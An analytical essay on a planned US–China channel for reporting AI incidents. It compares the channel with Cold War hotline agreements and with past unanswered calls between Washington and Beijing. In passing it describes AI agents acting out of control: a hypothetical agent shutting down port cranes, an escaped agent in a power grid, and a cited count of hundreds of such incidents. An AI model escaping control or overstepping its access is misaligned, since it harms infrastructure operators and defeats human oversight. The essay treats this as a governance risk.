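The table compares the public record with the 1971 agreement. The third column contains only what both governments published in September, and the last contains what Bessent added in his speech. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list the areas of work he described.

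| Question | 1971 agreement | Both governments, September 2026 | Bessent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | A possible detonation, an unidentified object or interference with warning systems, with a risk of nuclear war | "Incidents", undefined | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Who reports? | Both governments for a possible detonation; the observer for a warning | Empty | The country whose model is involved |
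| How fast? | Immediately | Empty | Promptly |
| Who must contain the problem? | The weapon's owner | Empty | Empty |
| Which activities need advance notice? | Some missile launches | Empty | Empty |
| How do the two sides consult? | By mutual agreement; from 1972, in a commission that met at least twice a year | A dialogue, with one exchange planned | Talks on testing and human control |
| Who operates the line? | The staff of the existing hotline | Empty | Empty |
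| What must the recipient do? | Nothing specified until the 1976 protocol | Empty | Empty |

Bessent's speech filled two of the eight cells in the September column, and the other six are empty. In mid-November the public still did not know what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

Expecting a finished agreement so soon would be unfair. Semenov presented the Soviet list in April 1970, and the American and Soviet governments signed seventeen months later. The channel currently looks more like the 1963 hotline, which also had no rule about when to use it. But the 1963 memorandum at least specified the equipment and who should receive the messages. The American and Chinese governments may have settled such matters privately, just as the American and Soviet governments kept the ATOM codes out of public view for decades.

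The missing notification threshold is the most serious gap. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche uses Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. According to EconoTimes' summary of the article, he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Either country could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

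Suppose an AI agent shuts down the cranes at a Chinese port and no message comes from Washington. If the two governments had agreed to notify each other of such events, Chinese officials could infer that Washington either did not know about the agent or was breaking its promise. Without that agreement, the silence could also mean that Washington knew about the agent but considered the matter too small to mention. Opening a channel could even make the silence look worse, because a suspicious official would wonder why nobody used it.

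Reporting everything would not work either. Wang cites the British research group CLTR, which recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. The two governments need to exclude most of these, and Wang expects them to argue about who decides. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security but did not specify whose. If each government considered only its own security, Washington could stay silent about the port because the cranes were Chinese. Wang writes that Beijing insists on equal treatment and does not want one side to control the definition.

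### Calls that Beijing did not take

Even a precise agreement would be of little use if the other side did not answer. China and the United States opened a direct line between their presidents in 1998. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to explain that it was a mistake, but Jiang did not take a call from him until 14 May. The 1971 agreement was designed for this kind of message, in which the side that knows what happened explains it to the other, but many people in China did not believe the explanation when it came.

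On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats in Beijing spent about twelve hours trying to reach someone who could discuss the collision.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Yet the two countries' top diplomats had spoken by telephone the day before the shootdown, so China was willing to talk but chose which officials could do so and when.

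American officials and scholars often attribute the unanswered calls to how China makes decisions. Chinese officials do not want to say anything to a foreign government until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. Others see the silence as a protest, because taking the call might look like accepting the caller's explanation. A third theory is that Beijing does not want American operations near its coast to feel safe. Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis hotlines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

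These explanations have different implications for AI. If the problem is slow decision-making, technical notices between engineers could get around it. If the problem is that China refuses to talk as a protest, a written notice avoids some of the difficulty, because the recipient can read it without agreeing to talk. The seat-belt argument fits surveillance flights better than escaped AI agents. Chinese commanders may hope that the risk of a collision will keep American aircraft away, but the risk of a misunderstanding does little to keep an escaped agent out of a Chinese network.

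In all three cases, however, an American was calling and China considered itself the injured party. The first serious notice on the incident channel could easily follow the same pattern, with Washington explaining that an American company's AI agent had broken into something important in China.

A less famous US–China agreement from September 2015 is probably a closer precedent. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They set up a ministerial dialogue to meet twice a year and a hotline for problems with those requests. The dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced it with a new one, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed as relations worsened. The incident channel has a similar design and could fail in the same way.

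The two countries already have plenty to quarrel about. Three days before their leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad. Bessent praised the agreement on military AI in an interview, but he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the strains on the relationship.

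A treasury secretary is also a little odd as the lead on this. Bessent's department doesn't test AI models or run the government's nuclear message center, but he deals with He Lifeng regularly and the two have been able to reach agreements. The risk is that they will use the channel as a bargaining chip in talks over tariffs or soybeans, as the accident measures became tied to missile limits in 1970. The September negotiators reduced this risk by leaving chip controls out of the AI talks, but He and Bessent still have to settle the tariffs.

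### Reasons to expect better

The main reason for hope is that most AI incidents involve companies. A Chinese engineer who receives an address to block concedes nothing by blocking it, whereas a Chinese officer who takes a call about a surveillance flight has to discuss American forces near China's coast, whose presence Beijing considers illegitimate. The two governments have managed this kind of exchange over satellite collisions, which both understood and wanted to avoid. For years NASA warned China about satellites that might collide, and in October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time and offered to move its own satellite.

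Both governments also seem worried, though they were slow to become so. In September Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese media treated American warnings as a trick to keep China behind, according to ChinaTechNews. Within weeks the two governments had agreed to the channel. On 24 September Xi told Trump that they could guard together against the misuse and malicious use of AI. That subject is wider than accidents, and the two governments are more likely to accuse each other over it, but Xi's remark suggests that he sees a shared danger.

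China's response to the ship story was also restrained. Although CNN's report had given Beijing grounds for complaint, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that they were not familiar with the matter, and the talks went ahead two days later.

Some calls between the two countries have also worked. Besides the reassurance before the 2020 election, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol, and the Chinese officer answered. If the Chinese government saw an unexplained AI agent moving through its power grid, it would also want to know what Washington intended, although it would be much angrier than it was then.

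The channel is also part of a wider effort that includes the planned memorandum on military crisis communication. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an attempt to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that AI cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

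Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are unlikely to agree on a definition of an AI incident by then, but each could name an office to answer the channel. The two offices could then exchange a test message to check whether both respond, before either has an incident to report.
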